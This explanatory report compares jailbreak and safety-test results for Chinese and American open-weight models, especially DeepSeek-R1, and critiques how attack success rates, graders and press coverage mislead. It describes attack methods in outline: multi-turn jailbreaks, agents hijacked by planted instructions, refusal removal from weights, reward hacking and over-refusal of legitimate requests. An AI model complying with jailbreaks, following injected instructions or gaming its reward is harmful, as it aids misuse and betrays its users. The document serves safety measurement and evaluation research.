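# Safety guardrails of Chinese and American open-weight AI models compared

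## How guardrails work and how tests measure them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn a prompt into an answer. Chinese companies that release open-weight models include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). American ones include Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma) and OpenAI (gpt-oss). Developers keep closed models on their own servers, and users reach them through a website or a programming interface (API).

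Since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, security firms, universities and government institutes have tested how readily Chinese models help with harmful requests and compared the results with those of American models. The public usually sees one percentage per model, but tests differ considerably in what that percentage counts.

### Where a guardrail sits

A guardrail is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A model-level safeguard is refusal behaviour that the developer has trained into the weights. A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor that the host runs alongside the model to screen prompts or answers. Often the filter is a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), divides safeguards more finely into input filters, safety instructions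 in the system prompt (text that the host puts ahead of every conversation), retrained weights, interventions while the model is writing, and output filters. Of these, only the retrained weights are in the file that people download.

Model-level safeguards come from safety post-training, which teaches a model what to refuse after the main training run. The main run teaches a model to predict text and does not specifically teach it to treat a request for malware differently from a request for a recipe. Developers then use some mixture of three methods. In the first, they show the model harmful requests paired with the refusals they want and adjust its weights until it produces similar replies. In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt, and the training shifts the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers,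 a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

How much safety training a developer does seems to matter more than the model's size. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared 33 models and defences and found no correlation between size and robustness within model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found large differences between families, which they attributed to training data and procedures. They also retrained a small model, based on Mistral 7B, to resist a strong automated attack. The attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. The retrained model scored 6.0 on a test of general ability, while Mistral's own chat version scored 6.5, so the protection may have made the model slightly less useful.

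Once the weights are public, however, users can remove those guardrails by altering the weights so that the model stops refusing. This is called refusal removal, and one form of it is abliteration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Most comparisons leave the weights unaltered and attack the model only through prompts. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, therefore treats its prompt-based results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

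### A test, from request to rate

A test begins with a set of harmful requests. Many testers draw theirs from HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in February 2024. It holds 510 requests on topics that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation, harassment and copyright. Of these, 400 are text only, made up of 200 plain requests, 100 that ask for copyrighted material and 100 that come with a background document. The team chose what to include by condensing the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. HarmBench therefore reflects what four American companies did not want their models to do. This matters when the model under test is Chinese, although few regulators anywhere would want a model to comply with most of the requests.

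HarmBench is meant to exclude requests that many people would make for good reasons. To compare it with older test sets, one of its researchers searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three sets. The researcher found answers for 55% of the requests from MaliciousInstruct and 50% of those from AdvBench, both older sets, but for none of the HarmBench requests that come with a background document. A model that fails on the older sets may therefore be providing information that people can already find on Google.

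The tester sends each request as it stands or wraps it in a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The model answers. A grader, sometimes a person and usually another model, compares the answer with the original request and decides whether the attacker got what the request asked for. The attack success rate (ASR) is then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

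so that 30 harmful answers to 100 requests make an ASR of 30%, and lower is safer. HarmBench writes the same thing as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where $y$ is the harmful behaviour, $g$ the attack method that produces the prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, $f_T(x_i)$ the model's answer up to a length of $T$ tokens (word fragments), and $c$ the grader, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Even $T$ matters. With the cruder graders of earlier studies, changing the length of the answer moved the ASR by up to 30%, and HarmBench fixes it at 512 for that reason.

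HarmBench counts an attempt as successful if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if it wrote malware that would never run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its competence, which is sensible for testing guardrails. But it means a high attack success rate on HarmBench doesn't measure how much dangerous help anyone received.

### What moves the rate

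Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which one attack was scored on a single try per request and the other on the best of 392. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once with probability 0.98. They also ran 160 supposedly harmful requests against Llama 2 7B Chat with no jailbreak. An earlier study had reported a 31% success rate with one try per request, and they got 83% by taking the best of 50 tries at a very high randomness setting. The two studies did not use identical graders, but much of the gap comes from counting the best of 50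 tries instead of a single try.

Attackers can try more than once, so a best-of-many rate can be more realistic than a one-try rate. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they have 10 attempts. But comparing a best-of-many rate for one model with a one-try rate for another is misleading.

Test results also depend on the number of messages. HarmBench uses one prompt and one answer. A multi-turn attack is a jailbreak spread over several messages, so the attacker can adapt to the model's answers. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) at the network company Cisco tested eight open-weight models and measured an average ASR of 13.11% for single prompts and 64.21% for multi-turn attacks. The order of the models changed too. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did slightly better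 than Google's much smaller Gemma 3 1B on single prompts (12.70% to 15.33%) but much worse on multi-turn attacks (86.18% to 25.86%).

*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, likewise found that attacks succeed more often as the number of turns increases. But this does not hold for every model. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) ran single-turn and multi-turn tests on 15 closed models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did 55.25 percentage points worse under multi-turn attack, while Amazon's Nova Lite did 34.74 points better, so a model's result on one test can't be converted into a result on the other.

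Test results also depend on the grader. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) wrapped 100 requests in nine kinds of jailbreak each, collected a small Qwen model's 900 answers and had eight graders sort them into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share marked as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, and the share marked as anything other than a refusal ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%. The same answers can therefore produce a reported failure rate of 1% or 61%, depending on the grader and on whether an evasive answer counts against the model. Much of the low end of the compliance range came from three small graders that marked harmful answers as evasions, especially answers framed as fiction or history. Without those three, the compliance share ranged from 12.2% to 24.8%, still a factor of two.

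Graders also err in the other direction, marking harmless answers as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used automated graders with 6,642 human labels on attacked models' answers to HarmBench requests. The human labellers used a five-point scale, from outright refusal to full compliance, and counted level 3 (partial help with caveats) and above as harmful. The automated graders agreed with them only slightly more often than chance. The sample was hard because people labelled only answers that another automated grader had already flagged, which excluded the easy refusals. But flagged answers are also the ones that count as successes, so they determine an ASR. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

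For comparing countries or companies, a grader that is wrong in the same way about every model does limited damage. One that is wrong in different ways can invent a gap. If a model's true rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two models with the same true rate of 50% and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. Suppose it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures for one model, and the figures are 90% and 30% for the other. The measured rates come out at 46% and 60%. Two equally safe models now look 14 points apart, and reporting the grader's overall accuracy would not have revealed it.

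### Four properties behind one number

A model might refuse 100% of plain harmful requests but fail on 95% of the same requests when they are wrapped in a jailbreak. A reporter could truthfully write either that it refuses every harmful request or that it fails 95% of safety tests. A tester who mixed both kinds of prompt in equal numbers would report a 47.5% failure rate, which doesn't match the model's behavior on either kind.

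Plain requests test whether a model refuses when someone simply asks, while jailbreaks test whether it still refuses when someone tries to get around its guardrails. Jailbreak results depend on how much effort the attacker makes. For its cyber requests, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the most effective one for that model. This is a tougher test than using one fixed jailbreak for every model, but a milder one than having an expert write new attacks.

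An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a browser. It is hijacked when instructions hidden in emails, documents or web pages make it act against its user, who has asked for nothing wrong. A model that is good at refusing malware requests can be poor at resisting hijacking, and the reverse is also possible. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test in which the agent gets a legitimate task and meets a planted instruction in the data it reads. The agent counts as hijacked if it carries out that instruction. The success rate depended heavily on the attack. Against an Anthropic model from October 2024, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest one developed for that model worked 81% of the time. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate over five malicious tasks from 57% to 80%.

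Over-refusal is refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. ASR cannot detect it, since a model that refused everything would score zero, the best possible result. If the test set includes legitimate requests labeled as harmful, over-refusal even improves the score. The 160 "harmful" requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined included questions about how subscriptions to adult websites work and how to do well on adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. Refusing all ten would have made a model look safe despite being unhelpful, while answering them all would have made it look dangerous. Measuring over-refusal requires a separate set of legitimate requests.

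### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If the question is whether Chinese developers build weaker guardrails than American ones, a comparison has to keep several other things equal.

- Open models belong beside open models. A closed service comes with its host's filters, and a gap between Chinese weights and an American service may say more about openness than about nationality.
- The models should be of similar capability and date. Training against attacks improved during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, which puts an older model at a disadvantage. Capability can cut the other way. Mazeika and colleagues saw the largest models fail more often on copyright requests, probably because small models could not recite the texts.
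- The requests, the attacks, the number of tries and the grader should be the same, and somebody should check the grader on each model's answers separately.
- So should the settings. Conley and Chang found that switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast went with a 44.83-point drop in multi-turn ASR. The exact model matters too, since developers also publish distilled models, smaller ones trained on the outputs of a larger one, and a result for the small model is not a result for the large one.
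- Weights belong beside weights, or a hosted service beside a hosted service.

Even careful testers break the last condition, sometimes for good reasons. For its July 2026 assessment, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and other Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. It used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through their APIs, with their system-level safeguards on during the safeguard tests. A company that hosted the Chinese model itself and used the American one through an API would face the same difference, so the comparison is useful to a buyer. But it doesn't separate the effect of Z.ai's safety post-training from the effect of the missing filters. That would require running an American open-weight model the same way, without added filters.

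## The first tests of DeepSeek-R1, January and February 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and five security companies published tests of its guardrails by the end of the month. KELA, which tracks cybercrime, was first with *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025). Unit 42, the research team of the large security vendor Palo Alto Networks, followed with *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*. On 31 January, Cisco posted a comparison of several models that it had run with University of Pennsylvania researchers, the start-up Enkrypt AI publicised its *Red Teaming Report* (2025), and Bachwani (2025) reported results from the security company Qualys in *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI*.

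All five presented their results as findings about DeepSeek, but Qualys and Unit 42 tested smaller distilled models, not R1 itself. Only Cisco compared R1 with an American open-weight model.

| Tester | Model tested | Access route | Size of test | Grader | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | R1 | Not given | 50 HarmBench requests | Automated grader, then people | 100% ASR | Five American models |
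| Enkrypt AI | R1 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 6.68% to 83%, depending on the category | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3 Opus |
| Qualys (Bachwani) | Distilled model, 8 billion parameters, built on Llama | Not given | 885 jailbreak attempts and 891 other checks | Qualys's own judge model, at least for the other checks | Failed 58% and 61% | None |
| KELA | R1 | DeepSeek's chat service and KELA's testing tool | A handful of examples | Not given | Jailbreaks worked, no rate | ChatGPT, in a few examples |
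| Unit 42 | Large distilled model, not named | Not given | Seven scenarios | Not given | Jailbreaks worked, no rate | None |

### Cisco's comparison of six models

Cisco's team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and ran an automated attack on each model. The attack generated many jailbreaks for each request, and the team counted the request as a success for the attack if at least one jailbreak got the model to give the forbidden help. An automated grader judged the answers, and people then checked the jailbreaks it flagged. Cisco said the total cost was less than $50.

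The manual check could catch answers that the grader had wrongly marked as harmful but not harmful answers that it had missed, so some of the rates below R1's 100% may be slightly too low.

Cisco published its comparison as a chart, and a few days later the same team released a paper on the attack. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for all six models. Five of them match the chart, but the figure for OpenAI's o1-preview differs from the chart's 26%, as reported by Fortune (2025). The last column below adds exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence intervals for a sample of 50.

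| Model | Developer | Weights | ASR | Successes in 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 100% | 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Open | 96% | 48 | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 86% | 43 | 73% to 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 64% | 32 | 49% to 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Closed | 36% | 18 | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Closed | 26% | 13 | 15% to 40% |

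In the paper, o1-preview's rate is 56%, more than double the figure in the chart. The researchers did not explain the difference, which may reflect a later run with a stronger version of the attack. At that rate, o1-preview still did far better than R1, but the gap between them falls from 74 percentage points to 44.

The two open-weight models did worst, perhaps partly because of how they were tested. Sabbaghi and colleagues reached Llama through Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, and ran it without Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. Gemini and o1-preview came with their hosts' moderation filters. These filters responded inconsistently, so when one blocked an answer, the team repeated the query three times before accepting the refusal. Cisco credited o1's "model guardrails" with blocking most attacks, but some of that resistance may have come from a filter outside the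 weights, and the chart doesn't show how much.

Llama is therefore the best comparison for R1 here. R1 failed every test and Llama, a leading American open model, failed 96% of them, so a reader told only about R1 would not know how close the two results were. This comparison does not address how much safety training Meta gave Llama.

### An attack too strong to tell the models apart

The 100% figure means that at least one jailbreak prompt succeeded for each request, not that R1 complied with every prompt. The attack produced 16 prompts in each of 15 rounds, so R1 could receive up to 240 prompts for a single request.

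Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested the other models with just one prompt per request. Llama's ASR was then between 34% and 56%, depending on the version of the attack. GPT-4o's was between 28% and 42%, and Claude's between 2% and 4%. The team did not run this weaker test on R1, for lack of time and resources, although it would have been more informative. When an attack succeeds against one model 96% of the time, there is little room for another to do worse, so the stronger test would give roughly the same result whether R1 was only slightly easier to jailbreak than Llama or could be jailbroken with the first prompt every time.

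Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark later allowed a wider range of results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores retrieved in November 2025, on a scale where 1 is safest. On HELM's version of HarmBench, R1 scored 0.47, compared with 0.66 for Meta's newer Llama 4 Maverick and 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5. But xAI's Grok-4, a closed American model, scored 0.40. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of direct harmful requests, R1 scored 0.98 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.99.

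These scores suggest that R1 had guardrails, and that they worked well against direct requests but were weaker than Llama 4's under attack. The scores don't show how R1 compared with the Llama model available when R1 came out, but they make it hard to read Cisco's result as evidence that R1 had no guardrails.

The automated attack also used only single messages, and Conley and Chang later warned that single-turn attack success rates alone may not be enough to base safety decisions on.

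### What 50 requests can show

Suppose R1's true ASR, over all the requests that the team could have drawn, is $p$. The chance of 50 successes in 50 is then $p^{50}$. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

$$p^{50}=0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.025^{1/50}\approx 0.929$$

So 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 93%. For Llama, 48 out of 50 is compatible with anything from about 86% to 99.5%. The intervals overlap a lot, but overlap is only a rough guide, and Fisher's exact test answers the question directly. Between them the two models resisted two requests, both times Llama. If the models were equally easy to jailbreak, those two failed attacks could have fallen anywhere among the 100 results. The chance that both would land on the same model, whichever model that was, is

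$$p = 2\cdot\frac{\binom{50}{2}}{\binom{100}{2}} = 2\cdot\frac{1225}{4950}\approx 0.49$$

A gap as large as the one Cisco found between R1 and Llama 3.1 405B would appear about half the time between two equally vulnerable models (p-value ≈ 0.5). Both models probably received the same 50 requests, which would make a paired test more suitable, but McNemar's exact test gives nearly the same result, a p-value of 0.5. Cisco's data therefore do not show that R1 was easier to jailbreak than Llama 3.1 405B.

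The results also don't show that the two models were equally safe, because 50 requests per model were too few to detect a difference of four percentage points. If the rates had stayed at 100% and 96%, the team would have needed about 150 requests per model to get a p-value below 0.05 with Fisher's test. The whole assessment cost less than $50, so a test of that size seems affordable.

The same sample is large enough to detect the bigger gaps. The p-value is about 0.01 for R1 against GPT-4o, and far smaller for R1 against Gemini, Claude and o1-preview. The test therefore supports the claim that R1 was easier to jailbreak than the closed American services, though their results also reflect any filters those services ran.

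These calculations account only for chance in which 50 requests were drawn. They don't show whether HarmBench's requests resemble what real attackers want, or whether the models would have ranked differently under a different attack.

### Attack successes reported as blocked prompts

Cisco's percentages are attack success rates, so higher is worse, but some readers took them as the share of prompts blocked. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, correctly stated that R1 had failed to block a single harmful prompt. It then wrongly stated that GPT-4o "blocked 86 percent of harmful prompts" and that Gemini blocked 64%, when those were the rates at which attacks succeeded.

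Those are the shares of requests on which the attack succeeded. Sabbaghi and colleagues call both figures attack success rates (ASR). TechCrunch's *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’* described GPT-4o's 86% and Llama's 96% as failure rates. GPT-4o blocked 14% of the requests and Gemini blocked 36%.

| Model | Blocked, according to CSIS | Blocked, according to Cisco's results |
|---|---|---|
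| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 36% |

The mistake turns a 14-point gap between R1 and GPT-4o into an 86-point one. It also reverses the order of the two American models, since Gemini resisted more often than GPT-4o. The commentary left out Llama as well. The correct numbers, with Llama's 4% included, would have shown readers that the best-known American open model and the most widely used American chatbot, ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4o), had also failed most of the time.

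The commentary used the comparison to argue that Western companies build secure systems while DeepSeek sacrifices protections for speed, and it recommended that President Trump ban DeepSeek. The Cisco figures support the claim about guardrails much less than the commentary suggested. Other arguments for a ban, including where DeepSeek stores its users' data and Chinese laws on cooperation with the intelligence services, don't depend on those figures.

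A smaller error appeared in TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*, which attributed the 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. The name seems to combine GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A commenter under Cisco's post read the chart correctly and pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o did not fare much better than R1.

### What "11 times more likely" compares

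Enkrypt AI tested R1 in five areas and reported these attack success rates: 83% for biased output, 78% for insecure code, 45% for harmful content, 13% for what it called CBRN content and 6.68% for toxic language. It then used ratios to compare R1 with three closed American models. Enkrypt AI (2025) led its press release with the largest ratio, reporting that R1 was 11 times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to generate harmful content.

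Enkrypt did not publish the other models' success rates. Each ratio is probably R1's rate divided by the other model's, so dividing R1's rate by the ratio gives an estimate of the missing rate. For harmful content, R1's 45% divided by 11 gives about 4% for o1.

| Test | R1, as reported | o1, implied | Claude 3 Opus, implied | GPT-4o, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 45% | 4% | 7.5% | 18% |
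| Insecure code | 78% | 17% | 31% | 62% |
| "CBRN" content | 13% | 4% | 4% | 6.5% |
| Toxic language | 6.68% | 2.7% | Close to 0% | 1.5% |
| Bias | 83% | Similar to R1 | 28% | Similar to R1 |

The ratios are a poor guide to the size of the gaps. R1 was 4.5 times as likely as GPT-4o to produce toxic language, a difference of about five percentage points. For insecure code the ratio was only 1.25, but the difference was about 16 points. On bias, Enkrypt called R1 "highly biased" and headlined the comparison with Claude 3 Opus, although it had found R1 similar to both OpenAI models.

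Ratios with a small denominator are also unstable, and Enkrypt did not report how many prompts it used, so readers cannot judge how precise the 11-fold difference is. If o1 had received 100 prompts in the harmful-content test and four had succeeded, the 95% interval for its rate would run from about 1% to 10%, and R1's 45% would be anywhere from 4.5 to 41 times as high. With 1,000 prompts, that range would be much narrower.

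The press release gave CBRN its usual meaning of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but the Enkrypt AI report describes the questions as covering chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. The 13% therefore includes an unknown number of hacking questions and, judging by that description, no nuclear ones.

The examples that Enkrypt chose to print are rather mild. The CBRN example is a question about how mustard gas damages DNA, which toxicology textbooks cover, and not a request for help making or using it. The insecure code example is a program that stays in memory after it finishes, an ordinary technique in DOS programming. The press release said R1 had drafted a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organisations, but the answer in the report is an essay about how recruiters manipulate people, presented as help in countering them. Other answers may have been much worse. But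 Enkrypt did not describe its grader, and if it counted answers like these as successful attacks, its rates partly measure how readily models discuss unpleasant subjects.

TechRadar then stretched the claim further in *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots*, which reported that criminals were 11 times more likely to exploit R1 than "other AI models". CSIS repeated the point. The ratio was 11 only against o1; it was 2.5 against GPT-4o and 6 against Claude 3 Opus. Enkrypt had measured only how often its own prompts worked, whereas how often criminals exploit a model depends on many other things, such as its price and whether they can run it privately.

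Even so, R1 did worse than all three American models in Enkrypt's tests on harmful content, insecure code, CBRN content and toxic language. This agrees with Cisco's finding that R1 was easier to jailbreak than closed services. Enkrypt tested no American open-weight model, so its results don't show whether R1 was worse than Llama.

### A Llama model with DeepSeek's name

Qualys tested DeepSeek R1 LLaMA 8B, which DeepSeek made by distilling R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. Bachwani clearly identified the model in the post, but the post's title named only DeepSeek, and parts of the text called the model "DeepSeek R1".

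Qualys ran two tests. In the first, it sent the model 885 attacks of 18 known jailbreak types, and the model failed 58% of them. In the second, it ran 891 checks in 16 categories, and the model failed 61% of them. The categories included crime, violence and self-harm, but also factual errors, unauthorised legal advice and encouraging users to rely too much on AI. The second figure is therefore not a measure of refusals, since a model could fail many of these checks without helping anyone do anything dangerous.

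A sample of 885 is much larger than Cisco's 50, and the simple 95% interval around 58% is about 55% to 61%. That interval is somewhat too narrow, because attacks of the same type tend to succeed or fail together. The bigger problem is that the figure describes only a small model that DeepSeek released and many people could run on their own machines. Publicly known jailbreaks worked on it more often than not, which is a useful warning to a company planning to use that model.

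The Qualys test does not show how R1 would have responded, because the small model it tested was built from Meta's weights and R1 was not. It also does not show whether DeepSeek's training weakened Llama's guardrails, because Qualys did not run the same attacks on Meta's own 8-billion-parameter chat model or any other comparison model.

The 58% and 100% figures also don't show that the small model was safer than R1, because they measure different things. Qualys counted every attack separately, while Cisco counted a request as a success if any of up to 240 prompts worked. If each of Qualys's 18 jailbreak types succeeded 58% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the model would resist all 18 for a given request would be $0.42^{18}$, or less than one in a million. The small model's failure rate under Cisco's scoring would then also round to 100%. Real jailbreaks aren't independent,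 so the true rate would probably be lower.

Unit 42 also tested a distilled model, which it described as one of the largest and most popular. It tried three multi-turn jailbreaks in seven scenarios, including malware, phishing and drug production, and all three worked. The first answers were often vague, but the researchers got usable detail by asking follow-up questions. The model refused a plain request for a phishing email, which fits the later Stanford scores showing that these models could refuse harmful requests, but not reliably when users tried to jailbreak them.

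Unit 42 reported high bypass rates but did not publish the rates or the number of attempts. It also wrote that it had no reason to believe the web-hosted versions of DeepSeek's models would respond differently. That may well have been right, but Unit 42 did not test it, and the responses could have differed because the hosted R1 was a different model and a host can add filters. The team chose these jailbreaks because they had already succeeded against other companies' models, so their success is weak evidence that DeepSeek's models were unusually vulnerable.

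### Old jailbreaks on DeepSeek's own service

Several of KELA's examples come from DeepSeek's hosted chat service, where any filters that DeepSeek ran would have been in place. Others come from AiFort, KELA's own testing tool. In the chat examples, DeepSeek's own product gave instructions that it should have refused to give, which suggests that the problem was not limited to people who downloaded the weights and ran them without filters.

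KELA tested R1 with two jailbreaks that had worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2023. According to KELA, OpenAI had since blocked one of them in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, at least in its original wording. The jailbreaks had been public for two years, so DeepSeek could have hardened R1 against them, but it apparently had not tried or had not succeeded. Although it consists of a few examples, this is probably the best evidence from these weeks that DeepSeek had put less effort into guardrails than OpenAI had.

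But KELA's few examples can't show how often the old jailbreaks worked, because it did not report how many attempts it made or how many failed. It called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT based on those patched jailbreaks and one direct comparison, in which R1 produced a table of supposed private details about OpenAI employees and GPT-4o refused. KELA noted that the details appeared to be false. So R1 gave inaccurate information as well as failing to refuse, and the possible harm was defamation more than a leak of private information.

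KELA also argued that R1 was easier to attack because it displays its reasoning, which lets an attacker see how the model is approaching a request. This is plausible, but KELA published no test of the same model with the reasoning hidden, so the size of any effect remained unknown.

### Testers who sell protection

All five companies sell products or services for securing AI systems. Cisco said its method was similar to the one in its AI Defense product and advised companies to buy guardrails from third parties. Enkrypt sells monitoring and filtering, Qualys invited readers to try its TotalAI platform, and KELA offered a free trial of AiFort. Unit 42's article ends with Palo Alto Networks' products and emergency phone numbers.

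Alarming results help to sell such products. This incentive would tend to push up the reported failure rates for every model, and it gave companies a reason to headline the model that was in the news. It gave them much less reason to invent a gap between Chinese and American models, because a company that sells filters can use a finding that GPT-4o failed 86% of the time just as well as one about R1.

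The methods are a better guide to how far to trust each result. Cisco's test is by far the strongest of the five. It used a public set of requests and included five other models, people checked the jailbreaks, and the team published a paper and code. Its weaknesses are the small sample and an attack so strong that it succeeded nearly 100% of the time against both open models. Enkrypt also compared models, but outsiders can't check the comparisons without the prompts, the numbers or the grader. Qualys gave counts for the wrong model. KELA and Unit 42 showed that certain jailbreaks could work, which a single success is enough to prove.

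Competitors also made claims, with even less evidence. In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said DeepSeek performed worst on the company's test for dangerous information about biological weapons. TechCrunch noted that Amodei did not specify which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested or give technical details. The claim may have been accurate, but without a method or a score it is weak evidence for a comparison.

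Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It did not test this explanation. The team attacked finished models and did not compare R1 with the model it was built from, or with a version trained in some other way. The result for Llama 3.1 405B also casts doubt on the explanation. Meta had released that model six months before R1, without DeepSeek's methods, and the attack succeeded against it 48 times out of 50.

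## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained and what retraining changed

DeepSeek's account of the training, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives little reason to think that R1 once had stronger safety mechanisms, as Cisco assumed when it suggested that cheap training methods had compromised them. DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict text but had no safety post-training. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, comes from the same base through separate post-training. R1 therefore never had V3's guardrails, and its refusals come from its own training.

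### Harmlessness came last

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek trained it in four stages. The table splits the last stage in two because the rewards changed partway through.

| Stage | Training material | What DeepSeek taught or rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cold start | Thousands of worked solutions | Readable, conversational reasoning |
| 2. First reinforcement learning | Mainly maths, code, science and logic problems | Correct answers, in one language |
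| 3. Supervised training | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | Correct reasoning, writing, factual answers, translation |
| 4a. Second reinforcement learning, first 1,300 steps | Reasoning problems | Correct answers |
| 4b. Second reinforcement learning, last 400 steps | The same, plus general prompts | Correct answers, helpfulness and harmlessness |

DeepSeek computed the harmlessness score with a reward model, a separate model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It scored the reasoning as well as the final answer. R1 may have learned to refuse some requests earlier, because stage 3 reused part of V3's training data, but the listed contents of that stage do not include refusals.

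DeepSeek probably trained R1 on only a fraction of its 12,000 harmlessness prompts. The first round of reinforcement learning used 32 questions per step. If the second round did the same, its last 400 steps covered 12,800 questions, including reasoning problems and helpfulness prompts. If DeepSeek drew from each collection in proportion to its size, roughly 1,000 to 2,000 of those questions concerned harmlessness.

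Guo and colleagues say they stopped at 400 steps because longer training on a reward model's scores can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without getting better. In their example, the reward from the helpfulness scorer kept rising while R1's results on programming problems fell. They don't show this happening with the safety scorer.

### R1 was not simply a less safe V3

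If reasoning training weakens refusals, R1 should do worse than V3 on safety tests. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models: R1, V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the version of that Llama model into which DeepSeek distilled R1, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Two of the researchers worked at Cisco. GPT-4o graded most of the answers. The table gives the percentage of safe outcomes, so higher is better. For jailbreaks and injected instructions, this is 100 minus the published attack success rate.

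| Test | V3 | R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | R1 distilled into Llama 70B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 38.8 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 46.0 | 70.1 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 14.6 | 7.4 | 27.1 | 22.3 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 82.2 | 49.6 | 70.4 | 43.2 | 95.4 |
| Phishing conversations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 15.4 | 26.1 | 17.9 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
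| Injected instructions | 65.7 | 59.8 | 74.9 | 61.0 | 84.5 |

R1 did better than V3 on policy violations and jailbreaks but much worse on the code interpreter. The gap on injected instructions is 15 attacks out of 251, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2).

By contrast, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, without filters, 85.9% of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with 36.4% of V3's. These results are hard to reconcile with Zhou's. The tests used different jailbreaks, and a model that resists one set can fail on another. R1 was probably less safe than V3 on cyber requests, but the evidence doesn't show which model is safer overall.

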